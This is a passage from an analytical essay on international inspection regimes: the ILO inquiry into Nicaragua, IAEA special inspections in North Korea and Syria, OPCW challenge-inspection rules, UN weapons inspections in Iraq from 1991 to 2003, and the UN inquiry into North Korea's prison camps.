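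It is less clear what the ILO could do about a violation after Nicaragua leaves. Under the Constitution, withdrawal does not affect obligations that arise under a ratified convention "or relating thereto". A lawyer could argue that these include the duty to answer complaints and cooperate with a commission. But Articles 26 and 33 refer to a "Member" that fails to comply, and a former member does not easily fit that description. The Governing Body would have a much stronger legal basis for acting if the commission reported before February 2027.

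This is now unlikely. The Governing Body appointed the commission's three members in June 2025, but lack of money delayed the work. It did not approve a reduced budget until its March–April 2026 session, with an estimated cost of US$810,244 and a fee of US$350 a day for each member. The draft decision did not guarantee that the inquiry would begin, so the employers' group proposed an amendment to ensure that it would. The European Union supported the amendment, arguing that further delay would mean less justice for the victims. The Governing Body then decided that work should start without delay.

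The commission first met in September 2026, eighteen months after the Governing Body set it up. By then, Nicaragua was about nineteen months into its two-year notice of withdrawal from the ILO. The commission that investigated Myanmar in the 1990s took more than a year to report. If this one takes as long, Nicaragua will have left before it finishes.

The commission costs little compared with the ILO's budget of several hundred million dollars, so cost is not really the obstacle. But the organization as a whole is short of cash because the United States, traditionally its largest contributor, has withheld payments. El Español's *El mal perder de Yolanda Díaz* (2026) reports a plan to cut about 120 of the ILO's 1,600 jobs. The Straits Times' *UN labour agency chief Houngbo wins second term* reports that the ILO appointed a US official as its deputy head in April 2026 but rescinded the appointment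 because of the late payments.

There is no sign that the United States withheld the money to protect Nicaragua, since it has cut funding across the UN, but the effect on the inquiry was much the same as if it had. Although no state can veto a commission of inquiry, one large contributor can slow every commission by not paying. A government that expects an investigation also has a reason to give notice of withdrawal early, since the two-year notice period begins when the Director-General receives its letter, even if the commission cannot yet afford to meet.

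## The right to demand entry to a suspected nuclear or chemical site

An ILO commission can learn a good deal about a country it cannot enter, because workers who have left can describe what happened to them. Fewer people witness the production of plutonium or nerve agents, and satellite cameras cannot see inside buildings. Unlike the ILO Constitution, the main nuclear and chemical agreements therefore contain a written procedure for getting inspectors into a place that the government has not declared.

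### The IAEA's special inspection

*The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), usually known as INFCIRC/153, is the model for safeguards agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In routine inspections, inspectors check declared nuclear material at agreed points in declared facilities. An inspection is "special" if it exceeds the agreed amount of routine inspection or involves access to other places or information.

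Paragraph 73 allows the agency to make a special inspection in two cases. The first is when the state has reported something unusual, such as a possible loss of material, and the agency wants to verify the report. The second is when the agency thinks it can't do its job with the information it has from the state, including the state's explanations and the results of routine inspections. The agency does not have to show that the state has broken the agreement.

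Under paragraph 77, the agency and the state must then consult at once, and the agency may gain access to additional places "in agreement with the State". If they disagree about whether the access is necessary, either side can take the dispute to arbitration, which could last for months. But under paragraph 18, the Board of Governors can call on the state to take an action immediately, even during arbitration, if it decides, on a report from the Director General, that the action is "essential and urgent" for verification.

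So the state's agreement is necessary in practice, but a state that refuses after the Board has made that decision breaks its safeguards agreement.

Under paragraph 19, if the Board then finds that the agency cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons, it may report the state to the UN Security Council and General Assembly, cut off the agency's technical assistance and suspend the state's membership rights. The Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board. An arbitration tribunal cannot review the finding, so the state cannot use arbitration to delay the referral.

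The agency hardly used this power for twenty years. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq found a weapons programme that routine safeguards had missed, and in February 1992 the Board reaffirmed that special inspections could cover undeclared sites. Romania invited a special inspection that year, after its new government disclosed secret nuclear work under the Ceaușescu dictatorship. North Korea was the first government to resist one.

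### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. In May it declared its nuclear material and said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single run at its Yongbyon nuclear complex in 1990. Separation, also called reprocessing, means dissolving used reactor fuel and extracting the plutonium chemically.

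IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces inside the reprocessing plant and took samples of plutonium and waste. Laboratories could then date the separation. Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which restarts the clock at zero. After *t* years, the ratio of americium-241 atoms to remaining plutonium-241 atoms is roughly

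2<sup>*t*/14.3</sup> − 1

which gives about 5 percent after one year, 10 percent after two and 16 percent after three. If North Korea had carried out only one run, all its plutonium should have been the same age. The samples instead pointed to runs in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The mix of plutonium isotopes in the waste also failed to match the plutonium that North Korea had shown the inspectors, although both should have come from the same fuel.

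This was strong evidence that the declaration was false, but it could not show how much plutonium was missing, because the ratio is the same in a speck of plutonium as in ten kilograms. The agency said the undeclared amount could be grams or kilograms. American intelligence analysts later judged that North Korea might have enough for one or two bombs, but this estimate depended on assumptions about how the reactor had run and how much fuel North Korea had removed.

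Measuring the waste could have narrowed the range, since each run leaves radioactive liquid roughly in proportion to the fuel that went in. American satellite images showed two places near the plant that looked like waste stores. North Korea had covered one with soil and trees and buried the lower floor of the other. It said they were military sites unconnected to the nuclear programme.

On 9 February 1993 the agency's Director General, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of both sites, and North Korea refused. The Board looked at the satellite images in a closed meeting and on 25 February called on North Korea to grant access without delay. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

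That treaty requires only three months' notice to withdraw, compared with the two years an ILO member must give. The departing state must explain which "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea cited American military exercises with South Korea and what it called the agency's bias. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance, concluded that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons, and reported the case to the Security Council.

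The Council adopted Resolution 825 on 11 May, with China and Pakistan abstaining. The resolution called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and honour its safeguards agreement, but imposed no penalty. Direct negotiation with the United States stopped the withdrawal, at least for a while. North Korea suspended its notice on 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

The agency then lost a second chance to work out the amount. In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor without letting inspectors select and set aside rods to measure. Those measurements might have shown whether the rods were the reactor's original fuel, as North Korea claimed, or replacements for fuel it had already removed and reprocessed. North Korea mixed the rods up, which made that history very hard to recover.

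In October 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in return for two power reactors of a type less suited to making weapons material. The deal postponed full compliance with safeguards, including inspection of the waste sites, until a significant part of the reactor project was complete. The deal collapsed in 2002, before the project reached that point, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the treaty with immediate effect, arguing that only one day remained of the notice it had given in 1993. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

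The request for a special inspection therefore did not get inspectors into either site. But it turned a technical disagreement about samples into an open refusal, which made the case much harder for other governments to ignore. American bargaining produced the freeze, which kept the reactor idle for eight years, though the United States might have had little to bargain over if the samples had not first shown that the declaration was inaccurate.

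### What the Additional Protocol changed

Iraq's hidden programme and events in North Korea persuaded governments that inspectors had to look for undeclared material as well as count what states declared. The IAEA explains that some of the new methods for doing this fitted within existing safeguards agreements, but others needed additional legal authority. In May 1997, the IAEA's Board approved a model agreement for granting that authority, the Additional Protocol.

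A state with a protocol must declare much more, including uranium mines, research that involves no nuclear material, and the manufacture of sensitive equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can ask to see these places and any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site. They can also ask to take environmental samples at any location.

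The main advantage of access under the protocol is probably political. A special inspection sounds like an accusation, and the agency has to justify it to a divided Board. Protocol access is an ordinary part of safeguards, so the agency can ask about an odd building before the question becomes an international crisis.

Under the protocol, however, a state that says it cannot provide access to an undeclared location for sampling need only make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency in some other way, such as by allowing samples nearby. The protocol also binds only states that have agreed to it. Around 140 have done so, but governments that are hiding nuclear activities have the strongest reason to refuse.

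### Syria's reactor at Dair Alzour

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria that American officials later identified as a nuclear reactor. Syria levelled the site, then let IAEA inspectors visit once, in June 2008. Their samples contained particles of processed uranium. Syria said these came from Israeli missiles, which the agency thought unlikely. Syria then refused to let inspectors return or visit three other places that seemed connected to the site.

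Syria had no Additional Protocol, so this was a fairly clear case for a special inspection. American officials publicly raised the possibility, but the agency never requested one, probably because Syria would have refused, the Board was divided, and the North Korean precedent was discouraging.

The Board was able to act without Syria having refused a special inspection. In May 2011 the agency reported that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The Board found Syria in non-compliance the following month, by 17 votes to 6 with 11 abstentions, and reported it to the Security Council, where Russia and China opposed any action.

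The evidence improved slowly after that. In 2024 the agency took samples at three locations linked to the reactor. At one, it found a significant number of man-made natural uranium particles, some consistent with the conversion of uranium ore concentrate to uranium oxide, according to Arms Control Today (2025). The decisive change was the overthrow of President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, after which the new government opened the former nuclear sites to inspectors.

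In August 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, watched the excavation of the reactor and visited a previously undeclared site where workers were unearthing about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods. The agency concluded on 1 September that the Assad government had failed to declare the reactor, a plant that made its fuel and the place where it stored the fuel (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). Grossi said the design was "very efficient" at producing material for nuclear weapons (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*).

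News reports differ on how certain the agency now is that the building was a reactor. Murphy writes that the agency confirmed the site was a reactor under construction, while a later Reuters report, *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*, says it confirmed that this was "very likely". The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026) may explain the difference, since it describes the agency as confirming its previous assessment. Either way, the fuel makes an innocent explanation unlikely.

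On 9 September 2026 the Board unanimously ended the non-compliance case, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe* (2026). Syria has supplied the missing accounting reports and design information, and the uranium is under IAEA seals and surveillance. The excavation continues, and the material's origin is still unresolved, as Farrey (2026) told the Board for the United Kingdom in *Syria*. The United Kingdom and the European Union want Syria to conclude an Additional Protocol.

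The 2011 finding turned out to be right, so an investigating body can reach a sound conclusion about a violation without getting back into the site. But inspectors still did not know where the fuel was. Tonnes of undeclared uranium stayed in Syria, outside safeguards and through a civil war, until a new government showed them the location.

### How a chemical challenge inspection works

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 gives inspectors a stronger right of entry, because a member may not refuse a challenge inspection that another member requests, even at an undeclared site. Under *Article IX*, members should first try to settle doubts by consulting each other whenever possible, but this does not limit their right to request an inspection.

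The requesting state sends its request to the OPCW's Director-General and Executive Council. It names the country, the airport or other point of entry where the inspectors will arrive, the type and size of the site, and the suspected violation. It can hold back the exact location at first, so that the other state has less time to prepare. The Convention then sets a series of deadlines:

| Deadline | What happens |
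|---|---|
| Within 12 hours of the request | The Executive Council can stop the inspection |
| At least 12 hours before the team lands | The OPCW tells the state which site it will inspect |
| Within 24 hours of landing | The state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| Within 36 hours of landing | The state brings the team to the perimeter |
| Within 108 hours of landing | The state gives the team access inside the perimeter |
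| Up to 84 hours, unless both sides agree to more | The team inspects the site |
| Within 30 days of the inspection | The team submits its final report |

The Council's voting rule favours inspection. The Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of all its members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. That means 31 of 41 members (Tucker, 2002, *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote, and a member that abstains or misses the meeting in effect supports the inspection. At the ILO, by contrast, an inquiry can begin only if a majority votes for it.

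The perimeter is the boundary of the area that the team may inspect. If the state objects to the requested perimeter, it can propose a different one, which must include the whole of the original area. If the two sides can't agree within 72 hours, the state's version stands. According to Tucker's account of a workshop of 28 experts, a state might want a larger area because it keeps inspectors further from the important buildings while they wait, and gives the state more places to hide what it has taken out of those buildings.

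During the talks, the team watches the exits and can search departing vehicles, but not personal cars or people. The state may have known the location for 48 hours by the time the inspectors reach the perimeter, and for 120 hours by the time it has to let them in. That is long enough to remove documents and small equipment, but it is much harder to remove a production line or clean every trace of a nerve agent from drains and soil.

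Once the team is inside, the rules on managed access let the state protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Under Part X of the Verification Annex to the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit the analysis of a sample to whether particular chemicals are present. It may also limit inspectors to a number of rooms that they choose at random. If it withholds full access to anything, it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern by other means.

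Britain tested these rules in practice inspections at its own government sites. It concluded that inspectors could have some access to even the most sensitive buildings, provided that staff prepared the site carefully. This is encouraging, but Britain was not hiding a weapon. A state hiding one could use the same coverings and delays, and inspectors would have to judge from its behaviour whether it was protecting a legitimate secret.

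The requesting state can also send an observer, who may advise the inspectors but cannot direct them. The accused state can turn the observer away, but the report will record the refusal. In one British exercise, the hosts confined an overly inquisitive observer to a small room, and the observer called a press conference to accuse them of concealment.

Tucker thought inspectors were unlikely to find evidence as clear as filled munitions. They would more likely report a pattern of anomalies, which the Executive Council would then have to interpret. If the state refused to admit the team, the Council could demand that it comply, and the OPCW's members could restrict the state's rights or take the case to the UN.

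### Why no state has asked for one

As far as the public record shows, no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. There had been none when Tucker wrote, five years after the Convention took effect, or when Trapp (2019) published *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The Arms Control Association (2021) was still urging members to set a precedent.

The threat of inspection may well have deterred some violations, which would help explain why no inspection has been carried out. But deterrence can't explain the cases in which one government accused another of cheating and still did not ask for an inspection. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the Convention, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay.

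Tucker mentions two risks for the accuser. The accused state, or a friendly state, might retaliate by demanding an inspection of one of the accuser's own military or industrial sites. Managed access reduces this risk but does not remove it. The accuser also has to say which site it suspects and why, and inspectors will do better if the accuser's observer tells them more. These disclosures could reveal a human source or an intercepted telephone line.

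The need to protect intelligence is a less convincing reason for not requesting an inspection in the best-known case, Syria. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) discusses a question from Paul Walker of Green Cross International, an environmental organization, who asked why the United States had not requested an inspection if it knew enough to choose targets. Bombing a building reveals that it is under suspicion at least as clearly as a request to inspect it does, though bombing gives the other side less time to empty it.

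Fear of failure fits the Syrian case better. Trapp, who helped develop the OPCW's inspection procedures, writes that governments seem to have considered a formal request too politically risky, and that a badly executed inspection could have damaged the mechanism. An inspection that found nothing would also have helped the Syrian government. In November 2017, OPCW inspectors had visited one of the three targets, a research centre at Barzah, and seen nothing inconsistent with the Convention.

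Governments also had the easier option of using fact-finding teams, which the OPCW's Director-General set up with Syria's consent to avoid a confrontation. But the terms of these missions depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support, and Trapp notes that this left them open to charges of bias and poor procedure.

The strongest evidence that the legal rules were not the obstacle is a decision the Executive Council made in September 2013, when Syria joined the Convention under threat of military strikes. The Council told the OPCW to inspect any other site in Syria that a member identified as part of the chemical weapons programme, unless the Director-General thought it unwarranted or consultations resolved the matter. The Council gave itself no power to stop such an inspection, but no government used this right to name a site either.

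Letting an organization's own staff request entry would spare governments from making the accusation, but the staff may also be reluctant to ask. The IAEA's Director General can already request entry. He did not do so over Dair Alzour, perhaps because he too had to consider how a Syrian refusal would affect his agency's authority.

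## Weapons inspection imposed on Iraq, 1991 to 2003

Governments have been reluctant to request intrusive inspections under treaties, but the Security Council ordered them in Iraq in April 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven Iraq's army out of Kuwait. The inspectors had stronger rights than any arms-control treaty provides, and they uncovered most of what Iraq was hiding. Even so, the United States, Britain and a few allies went to war in 2003 over weapons that Iraq no longer had.

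### The terms of the ceasefire

*United Nations Security Council Resolution 687* (1991) made the formal ceasefire depend on Iraq accepting its terms. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, and any material or research for nuclear weapons. It had fifteen days to declare what it had and where. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would inspect the chemical, biological and missile sites, and the IAEA would inspect the nuclear ones. UNSCOM could add any location for either body to inspect, so Iraq could not exempt a site from inspection by leaving it out of its declaration.

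The inspectors also had a broader job than they would have had under a treaty. They were to take possession of the forbidden items and destroy them, except for missiles, which Iraq was to destroy under their supervision.

Iraq was under economic pressure to cooperate, because other countries could not buy its oil until the Council agreed that Iraq had completed every disarmament step. Any permanent member could therefore keep the embargo in place by vetoing that agreement. Iraq also faced the threat of force. The Council had authorized the war in November 1990, and the United States and Britain argued that a serious breach of the ceasefire would revive that authority. France and Russia, among others, thought only the Council could decide this.

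Iraq accepted the terms that April. It had little choice, but it could not claim that unlawful force had made its consent void, because the Council had authorized the war. The resolution gave Iraq and the inspectors about three months for the main work of handing over and destroying the weapons.

### The hidden enrichment programme

Iraq at first denied having a nuclear weapons programme, though it had spent years trying to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs. One of its methods used calutrons, machines that separate out the lighter uranium-235 atoms with a magnetic field. The United States had used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned them as inefficient, and foreign intelligence services were not looking for them in Iraq.

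Intelligence from a defector and satellite images led the inspectors to army camps where Iraq was hiding the equipment. On 28 June 1991 they photographed trucks taking calutron parts out of one camp while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. Iraq admitted the enrichment work on 7 July. In September inspectors found papers on bomb design in Baghdad. When they refused to give the papers back, Iraqi guards kept the inspectors in a car park for four days.

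IAEA inspectors had visited Iraq's main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha for years under routine safeguards, while undeclared work went on in other buildings there. UNSCOM and the IAEA found the programme within about three months because they could use intelligence and inspect sites Iraq had not declared.

### Seventeen tonnes of growth medium

Biological weapons were harder to find. A plant that makes vaccines or animal feed can produce anthrax with much of the same equipment. Iraq maintained until 1995 that it had done only a little defensive research, with ten people. UNSCOM made progress by examining Iraq's purchases, particularly of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria.

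In autumn 1994 UNSCOM tried to account for the equipment and growth medium Iraq had acquired, according to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official inquiry into the 2003 war. That December it asked several governments for records of sales to Iraq, which were valuable because Iraq could not alter them. JTA, a Jewish news agency, reports that Israel supplied papers on 10 tons of growth medium from Oxoid, a British company.

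The method is a subtraction:

unexplained remainder = amount supplied − stock found − proven use − proven destruction

UNSCOM reported in April 1995 that an Iraqi state purchasing agency had imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth medium in 1988 (United Nations, 1995). UNSCOM had found about 22 tonnes still in storage, which left 17 tonnes unaccounted for. Iraq said its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. Even if all the medium they used from 1988 to 1994 came from this purchase, that would explain less than 1.4 of the missing 17 tonnes.

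Iraq said that the health ministry had needed the medium for diagnostic tests and that someone had ordered too much by mistake. But hospitals normally buy it in packages of a kilogram or less, because it spoils quickly after opening, and this shipment came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The shipment left out the types hospitals used most and consisted of types suitable for producing anthrax and botulinum toxin. Iraq had also bought more in 1989 and 1990, which made a single mistake hard to believe.

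Iraq said the missing 17 tonnes of growth medium had gone to hospitals in regions where rioters destroyed the medium and all the paperwork after the war. No hospital in a region without riots had received any, and Iraq had not tried to resupply the affected hospitals from the 22 tonnes it still had. It produced documents to support part of this story, then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

None of this proved that Iraq had made a weapon, because UNSCOM could not tell from the subtraction where the missing medium went. UNSCOM therefore considered what else Iraq had bought or tried to buy. Iraq had a dryer that could turn bacteria into particles small enough to spread efficiently as a weapon, and a supplier confirmed that Iraq had tried to order virulent strains of anthrax. The evidence supported little more than UNSCOM's conclusion that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had bought these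 supplies for biological weapons and used some of them.

*Iraq's Biological Weapons Program*, an account of the inspections, says that at least two Council members had begun pressing for an end to the trade sanctions, and that the finding convinced them Iraq was hiding a major programme.

On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents for offensive use but denied putting them into weapons. Five weeks later Hussein Kamel, a general who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq blamed him for the concealment and on 17 August admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. Three days later, Iraqi officials sent the inspectors to a farm where a locked chicken house contained boxes of documents totalling more than half a million pages. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) describes these events and gives Iraq's revised production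 figures, including at least 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,500 litres of anthrax.

Iraq had admitted producing biological agents before the defection, in large part because of the growth medium. The defection revealed the bombs and warheads, but politicians later cited it as the event that exposed the biological programme.

### How Iraq falsified the account

This kind of subtraction works best for goods that a state must import from a few suppliers, which may include AI chips. But a state can falsify its figures for use and destruction, and if it knows how much is unaccounted for, it can invent uses that add up to that amount. Iraq declared that it had destroyed 89 missiles in 1991, when it had destroyed only 83. The inflated figure concealed missiles that it had used in secret tests. UNSCOM also strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted its figures for biological production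 in July 1995 to explain the missing growth medium.

In the summer of 1991 Iraq destroyed many weapons without inspectors present, which the resolution did not allow, and it did not tell UNSCOM until March 1992. It said that the order to destroy the biological weapons had been oral, and nobody seemed able to recall the date. If Iraq had destroyed a weapon but could not prove it, the weapon remained unaccounted for, along with any that Iraq might still be hiding.

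### Blocked sites and the charge of spying

By 1996 inspectors had dealt with most of the weapons. UNSCOM reported that "relatively minor, but highly significant, quantities remain unaccounted for" (United Nations, 1996). To find them, it investigated how Iraq was hiding things, which led it to the security services that had collected the weapons documents in 1991. These services also protected President Saddam Hussein, so Iraq could say, with some justification, that searching their buildings endangered him, even though it had agreed to let inspectors go anywhere.

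Iraq began refusing access to some of these sites. In June 1996 the UN Security Council called this a clear violation in *Resolution 1060* (1996), but the refusals continued. Iraq later barred UNSCOM's American staff and closed a growing number of "presidential sites" to inspectors.

In February 1998 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, negotiated a compromise in Baghdad over inspections of Iraq's presidential sites. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait*, the agreement set special procedures for inspecting eight of them, and the Security Council threatened the "severest consequences" for any violation. Inspectors visited the sites that spring, accompanied by diplomats. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organization, somewhat overstates the concession when it says that Annan exempted the sites from inspection.

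Iraq also accused UNSCOM of spying for the United States. In early 1999 American newspapers, citing US officials, reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations as cover for its own eavesdropping, so the charge was at least partly true. UNSCOM was vulnerable to the charge because it relied on governments for much of its staff, equipment and intelligence. It had some reason to listen to the radio traffic of the Iraqi services that were moving documents, but the same recordings could help someone locate Saddam Hussein.

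The spying gave Iraq a much better argument for refusing access and made UNSCOM harder for other governments to defend. It does not explain Iraq's earlier deception, which began in 1991.

Iraq had another reason to stop cooperating. Under Resolution 687, the oil embargo was to end once Iraq disarmed, but in 1997 the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, rejected the idea that sanctions should end once Iraq met its weapons obligations. The United States could veto lifting the embargo, so disarming might not be enough.

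In October 1998 Iraq ended its cooperation altogether. UNSCOM withdrew its inspectors in December, shortly before American and British air strikes, and they never returned. Their departure ended the monitoring of known sites, which had worked well. In 1995 UNSCOM had more than 40 cameras at 16 missile facilities, and the footage had shown Iraqi staff using machines that UNSCOM had told them not to use. For four years after the inspectors left, governments had to judge Iraq mostly from old accounts, satellite images and defectors.

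### The inspections of 2002 and 2003

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), under Hans Blix, the former head of the IAEA. Its inspectors worked for the UN instead of being on loan from governments. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, UNMOVIC at first could not share classified information with intelligence agencies. These changes addressed the spying charge, but Iraq still kept UNMOVIC out for almost three years.

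Iraq gave way in autumn 2002, when the United States was preparing for war. In November, according to the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Saddam*, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply. The Council demanded a new declaration within 30 days, private interviews with scientists, and access to presidential sites on the same terms as other sites. It also recalled that it had warned Iraq of "serious consequences".

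Inspectors worked in Iraq from 27 November 2002 to 18 March 2003. These are the totals in the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*:

| Body | Inspections | Sites | Sites never inspected before |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNMOVIC | 731 | 411 | 88 |
| IAEA | 237 | 148 | 27 |

Iraq was far more cooperative about access than it had been in the 1990s. UNMOVIC (2003) reported in February that it had given no notice of any inspection, that access had been prompt in almost all cases, and that it had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew where the inspectors were going. By then it had taken more than 200 chemical and 100 biological samples, and the results so far were consistent with Iraq's declarations.

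UNMOVIC did find some violations. It found a few empty chemical warheads and a new missile, the Al Samoud 2, that exceeded the 150-kilometre range limit. Iraq destroyed about 70 of these missiles under supervision before the inspectors left. But UNMOVIC found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons beyond remnants that earlier inspectors knew about. On 7 March the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that three months of inspections had produced no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme.

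Interviews went less well. Inspectors asked to speak privately with 54 scientists but managed to do so with only 14. Early on, some scientists insisted on having a witness in the room. They may have been protecting secrets, or they may have wanted someone who could confirm to Saddam Hussein's government that they had not given any away.

Blix did not tell the Council whether Iraq had chemical or biological weapons. UNMOVIC said most of the old questions about them remained open because there was too little supporting evidence from documents, testimony or physical remains.

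### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the United States sent its own organization, the Iraq Survey Group, to look for the weapons. It could go anywhere, question captured officials and read captured files. It worked from May 2003 to September 2004, according to *The Iraq Survey Group and the Search for WMD* by Charles Duelfer, who led the group in its final months. He had previously been UNSCOM's deputy chairman, so he knew the unresolved questions well.

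According to the Iraq Inquiry, Duelfer's report concluded that Iraq had essentially destroyed its capability in 1991 and that Saddam Hussein wanted to rebuild it once sanctions ended. Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* (2004) reports that Iraq's chemical and biological weapons stockpiles and its nuclear programme were gone.

This comparison favoured the inspectors. The IAEA had been right about the nuclear programme. UNMOVIC had found no chemical or biological stockpile because there was none, though it had not been able to confirm that. UNSCOM's work in the 1990s had probably been more successful than its inspectors knew, since inspections and sanctions had given Iraq a strong reason not to restart its weapons programmes.

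The group still could not fully account for Iraq's weapons. RFE/RL reports that Duelfer told the US Senate he could not definitively answer some questions about retained stocks, though he judged that there were none. If a search of an occupied country could not settle those questions, Iraq probably could not have settled them by handing over more documents in 2003.

A 2005 supplement to the group's report explains part of the gap. The missing anthrax no longer existed. Iraqi scientists had dumped it near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces in 1991, and they were too afraid of him to tell the UN.

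### Why governments still believed in hidden weapons

The success of 1995 made the later mistake easier. Iraq had given a false explanation for a large gap in its accounts, so it was reasonable to distrust its next explanation. But the growth medium had shown that Iraq once ran a programme, while the question in 2003 was whether Iraq still had weapons. A gap could mean that Iraq had hidden them, but it could equally mean that Iraq had destroyed them without records, lost them in the war or miscounted them in the first place.

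Analysts often inferred possible weapons from missing ingredients. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraqi Chemical & Biological Weapons (CBW) Capabilities* reported that Iraq had enough growth medium to make over 16,000 litres more anthrax than it had acknowledged. To infer a present threat from this figure, one has to assume that Iraq used all the missing medium to make anthrax, that it hid the anthrax instead of destroying it, and that the anthrax was still potent years later. Each assumption was possible, but the calculation gave no evidence for any of them. Eisenstadt, an analyst at the Washington Institute, judged that Iraq "probably retains" growth medium and munitions, and then listed what remained unaccounted for.

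Even a few unaccounted-for weapons could support this kind of suspicion. According to the Arms Control Association, UNSCOM effectively accounted for 817 of the 819 Scud missiles Iraq had imported, but UNMOVIC said it could not rule out that Iraq had kept some. The Congressional Research Service reports that British intelligence believed Iraq was hiding up to ten.

The rules also required Iraq to show that it had disarmed. This was fair, since Iraq had the records and had lied repeatedly. But a government's failure to prove that it destroyed a weapon does not prove that the weapon still exists. American and British leaders often went from saying that Iraq had not proved it destroyed its weapons to saying that it still had them.

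By this stage, a true statement from Iraq was hard to tell from a false one. In December 2002 Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages, which said that it had no weapons of mass destruction. This was broadly correct, but the declaration mostly repeated old material and left old questions unanswered, which made it less convincing. The American ambassador to the UN, John Negroponte, said that Iraq had "spurned its last opportunity", according to RFE/RL's *Iraq Report* (2002).

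Access did not resolve the doubts about Iraq, because doubters could explain an empty site as one that Iraq had cleaned. In February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, showed the Council satellite images as evidence of such cleaning. Blix replied that the images could show something else. By then UNMOVIC had visited all but one of the sites that Britain had recommended, according to the Iraq Inquiry. This should have made British officials less confident in their intelligence. But they complained that some early visits had been superficial and that few of the inspection staff had experience of Iraq.

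The complaints had some basis, and nobody could search a whole country in four months. Duelfer also found that Saddam Hussein wanted others to think he had more weapons than he did, according to PBS (2004). Even so, Duelfer said after the war that Iraq's decision to admit the inspectors was a "key indicator" that it had no large stockpiles, though he had expected to find more.

Probably no result would have satisfied the American government, which wanted Saddam Hussein removed and had an army waiting in Kuwait. France, Germany and Russia had the same inspection reports and concluded that the inspectors should have more time. The inspectors left Iraq on 18 March 2003, and the invasion began two days later.

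## Reaching a finding from outside, and what a refusal proves

The UN's inspectors could not settle the question of Iraq's weapons even with good access, yet other investigators have reached much firmer conclusions about countries that kept them out. This is largely because they were trying to answer different questions. An investigator can show that something happened by gathering enough good evidence, some of which may already be abroad, but would have to look everywhere to show that a state is hiding nothing.

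### North Korea's prison camps

In March 2013 the UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected governments, set up a commission of inquiry on North Korea. Michael Kirby, a former judge of Australia's High Court, chaired it. According to Live Encounters, North Korea rejected the commission's mandate, refused it entry and disputed its findings. *United Nations Commission of Inquiry on North Korea* notes that North Korea was already the only state to have accepted none of the recommendations from the UN's regular review of its human rights record.

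The commission sought testimony from people who had left North Korea. About 80 witnesses testified at public hearings in Seoul, Tokyo, London and Washington. The commission interviewed more than 240 others in private, many of whom feared for relatives still there. It invited the North Korean government to take part in the hearings, but the government declined.

North Korea denied that it had political prison camps. Former prisoners, guards and neighbours described them, and the commission compared these accounts with commercial satellite images. An image can confirm that a guarded settlement exists where a witness says it does and show whether it is still in use. It can't show why people are there or how the guards treat them, so the most serious findings depended on testimony.

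The United Nations' *Report of the commission of inquiry on human rights* (2014) concluded that North Korean officials had committed crimes against humanity and estimated that four large camps held between 80,000 and 120,000 political prisoners. The range is wide because the commission could be much surer that the camps existed than of how many people they held.

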